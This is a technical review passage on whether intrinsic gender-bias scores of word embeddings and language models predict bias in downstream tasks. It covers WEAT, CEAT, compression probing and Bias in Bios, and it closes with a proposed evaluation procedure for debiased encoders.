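
Much of the problem may lie in WEAT's word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors at different levels of bias. It ran the test once with WEAT's usual lists of career, science and art words, and once with words taken from the downstream test, such as the occupations in WinoBias. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations for gender bias.

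| Downstream test | WEAT's usual words | Words from the downstream test |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

WEAT predicted the order on WinoBias well only when it used matching words. With the usual words, it did not show even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec.

However, the comparison changed two things at once, because Katô and Miyao also used an expanded version of each word list to make the vectors more or less biased. In the matched condition, they moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from gendered words, then ran two tests that both depend on those occupations. A high correlation is easier to get this way than among vectors that differ for unrelated reasons. A good WEAT score also did not rule out bias in the task, since the F1 difference on WinoBias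 was still around 0.1 when WEAT was zero.

For hate speech, matching the words barely helped. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the system's decision depends on more than the words on a list. WinoBias is closer to WEAT because it directly tests which occupation a system connects with a pronoun. Classifying biographies seems more like detecting hate speech, which would make its bias harder to predict from a word list, but Katô and Miyao did not test it.

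### Comparing published encoders

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested 19 published models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and several versions of GPT-2. Their intrinsic measures included CEAT, which adapts WEAT to vectors that depend on context, and Kurita and colleagues' log probability score. For each measure, Cao and colleagues calculated how much the scores varied between groups, such as women and men, and then correlated these variances across the models.

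CEAT normally compares pleasant with unpleasant words. In a second run, Cao and colleagues replaced these with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from a dataset of online comments. The table gives the Pearson correlations for gender.

| Downstream measure | CEAT, usual words | CEAT, toxicity words | Log probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
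| False alarms in hate speech detection | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

Matching the words to the task raised one correlation from 0.21 to 0.91, but that task was text generation, which encoders are not normally used for. The correlations stayed close to zero for the two tasks that involved fine-tuning a classifier. StereoSet scores were no better as predictors, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.21 for two measures of stereotypes in generated text.

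The tests of generated text also excluded seven of the 19 models as unsuitable for writing, so those correlations were calculated from only 12. None of the 19 had been debiased, which Katô and Miyao criticise because it limits the range of bias among them. The models also differed in size, design and training data, any of which could affect one measure more than the other.

Delobelle and colleagues ran the study closest to the five-encoder example above. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on Bias in Bios and compared the gaps with a range of intrinsic scores. A version of SEAT that uses the word's own vector correlated strongly with the gaps, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly.

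Most of the correlations were negative. Delobelle and colleagues call this expected because a higher score on Bias in Bios means more bias. That explains a negative correlation only when a higher score on the intrinsic measure means less bias, which is not the case for CrowS-Pairs. With five models, even a strong correlation could be due to chance.

Their other experiments show how much an intrinsic score depends on details that should not matter. They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations and checked whether different sentence templates ranked them in the same order of bias. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their results had a slight negative correlation when the test used the vector for the whole sentence. The rankings were more consistent across templates when it used the occupation word's vector. If two wordings of the same test produce conflicting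 bias rankings, at least one of them will be a poor guide to bias in a downstream task.

Kaneko and colleagues' study is the most relevant to intermediate training because it compared seven encoders and included debiased versions of them. It compared three intrinsic scores, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA, with bias on Bias in Bios, gendered STS-B and Bias-NLI. AULA uses the whole sentence without blanks and gives more weight to words that receive more attention.

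Kaneko and colleagues found only weak correlations between encoders' intrinsic bias scores and bias in downstream tasks. The correlations were also weak when they measured the intrinsic scores after fine-tuning, so changes to the encoder during fine-tuning cannot fully explain the result. They advise against using an intrinsic score alone to decide whether an encoder is fit for a downstream application.

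### Whether compression does better

Orgad and colleagues predicted bias better using compression, a probing score that rises as gender becomes easier to read from the vectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary task data and on versions altered to reduce bias, with ten random seeds for each. For the occupation task, the altered data had equal numbers of women and men or no explicitly gendered words. For pronoun resolution, it had gender-swapped copies, no names, or both changes. They then froze each fine-tuned encoder and trained a new output layer on the ordinary data.

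The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in a downstream measure accounted for by a straight-line prediction from the intrinsic score. "Sufficiency" measures whether women and men with the same predicted label are equally likely to actually have that label.

| Task and downstream measure | Compression | Compression, new output layer | CEAT | CEAT, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, F1 difference | 0.821 | 0.709 | 0.246 | 0.005 |
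| Pronouns, total true positive rate gap | 0.817 | 0.752 | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| Occupations, total true positive rate gap | 0.049 | 0.449 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| Occupations, total precision gap | 0.174 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Occupations, sufficiency | 0.202 | 0.567 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

Compression was the better predictor in every row of the table. For occupations, it was a weak predictor until the new output layer brought back bias that balanced task data had hidden. Compression is therefore most useful to people who plan to reuse an encoder.

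The high figures for pronouns call for some caution because the systems' averages form two clusters, and a straight line fits any two clusters well. Systems trained with gender-swapped task data had average compressions of 1.50 and 1.54 and F1 differences of 2.3 and 2.4. Those trained without it had compressions of 1.98 and 2.07 and F1 differences of 6.6 and 7.3. The result shows that swapping the task data lowered both numbers, but it is weaker evidence that compression can rank systems within a cluster.

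Orgad and colleagues also measured compression after fine-tuning on the task. A developer who wants to avoid fine-tuning every candidate encoder needs a score measured before fine-tuning, which they did not test in this experiment.

Even after fine-tuning, how well encoder scores predict bias in tasks depends on the text used for the probe. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) repeated the comparison for the occupation systems but measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies. For sufficiency, *R*² fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and the relationship with the other downstream measures also disappeared.

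Like the matched word lists, this suggests that an intrinsic measure predicts best when it uses material from the task itself. That weakens the case for using one, because someone who already has the task's texts with gender labels and has fine-tuned the encoder needs only the correct task labels to measure the bias directly.

### Evidence from larger language models

Researchers have recently found stronger correlations in decoders, but mostly while studying a different question. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. They measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the sentence contained "he" instead of "she". They measured this both from the model's word probabilities and with a multiple-choice prompt, and the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in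 every model.

Each of those correlations is calculated across 40 occupations within one model. It shows that a model that associates "he" with mechanics before prompting still does so afterwards, but not that the less biased of two models will remain less biased. In a rough check using Sivakumar and colleagues' averages, Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four models before prompting but the second least biased when the prompt included worked examples. The rank correlation across the four models was only 0.40.

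The conditions were also close to ideal for prediction, because the sentences, the measure and the weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning an encoder on biographies changes all three.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) also compares occupations within a model. For each occupation, the researchers correlated the gender component of first names' vectors with the probability that the model predicted that occupation. The Spearman correlation between this result and a measure of bias in the model's predictions was 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. The researchers still warn of inconsistencies and say that bias is difficult to predict from a model's representations. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) reports that intrinsic and downstream scores correlate when a model learns a task from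 examples in its prompt, but warns that deploying a model without downstream tests is a substantial risk.

Lum and colleagues tested whether a short test can pick the least biased model. They compared three artificial tests with three realistic writing tasks, in which models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users and exercises for people learning English. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three artificial tests. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random.

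The best model also differed between the writing tasks. A downstream test therefore may not predict bias in other tasks well, and a good result on Bias in Bios does not show that an encoder is safe for search or for detecting toxic comments.

### What to test before claiming less bias

Many papers claim success on much less evidence. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that a third reported only intrinsic measures. The papers that did report downstream results typically used three measures or fewer, usually without explaining the choice.

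Changing the test data can reverse the sign of a bias measure. Orgad and Belinkov evaluated one occupation classifier on the original Bias in Bios test set and on a version with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between the precision gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on the balanced one. The correlation for the true positive rate gap changed little, from 0.78 to 0.75.

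For an encoder that has gone through intermediate training, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Name the task and the harm before testing, such as overlooking qualified women when selecting job applicants.
2. Train a control encoder for the same number of steps on the unswapped text, and run every test on the original, the control and the debiased encoder.
3. Run at least one test of word predictions, with occupations that the training did not target, and report a language modelling score beside it. If the encoder is meant for reuse, also measure compression on text from the intended task.
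4. Fine-tune all three encoders with the same data and settings on at least two different kinds of task, such as classifying biographies and resolving pronouns. Include the real application if there is one.
5. Report accuracy for women and men separately, and more than one summary of the gap. Use a balanced test set or show the results on both versions.
6. Include the original encoder fine-tuned on gender-swapped task data in the comparison.
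7. Report every test in the plan, including those on which bias increased, with the variation between runs.

The number of runs matters more than most researchers allow for. A researcher needs about 16 fine-tuning runs per encoder to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs. MABEL's improvement in the RMS gap on Bias in Bios was about one standard deviation, and He et al. used three runs. Sixteen runs are practical for encoders this small, but a claim about BERT in general also requires testing several separately pretrained copies.

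Downstream tests can also help decide when to stop the intermediate training. Parihar and colleagues scored their encoders on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs after each pass over the text. They also fine-tuned BERT at each stage to measure bias on Bias in Bios, inference and sentence similarity. An engineer who uses downstream tests to choose a stopping point should save some test data for the final evaluation.

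Researchers who have only intrinsic results can still report what they measured, for instance that the encoder now gives "he" and "she" nearly equal odds in sentences about occupations the training did not target. To claim that the encoder will make a recruitment system fairer, they need results from a fine-tuned system that handles job applications, or at least biographies.
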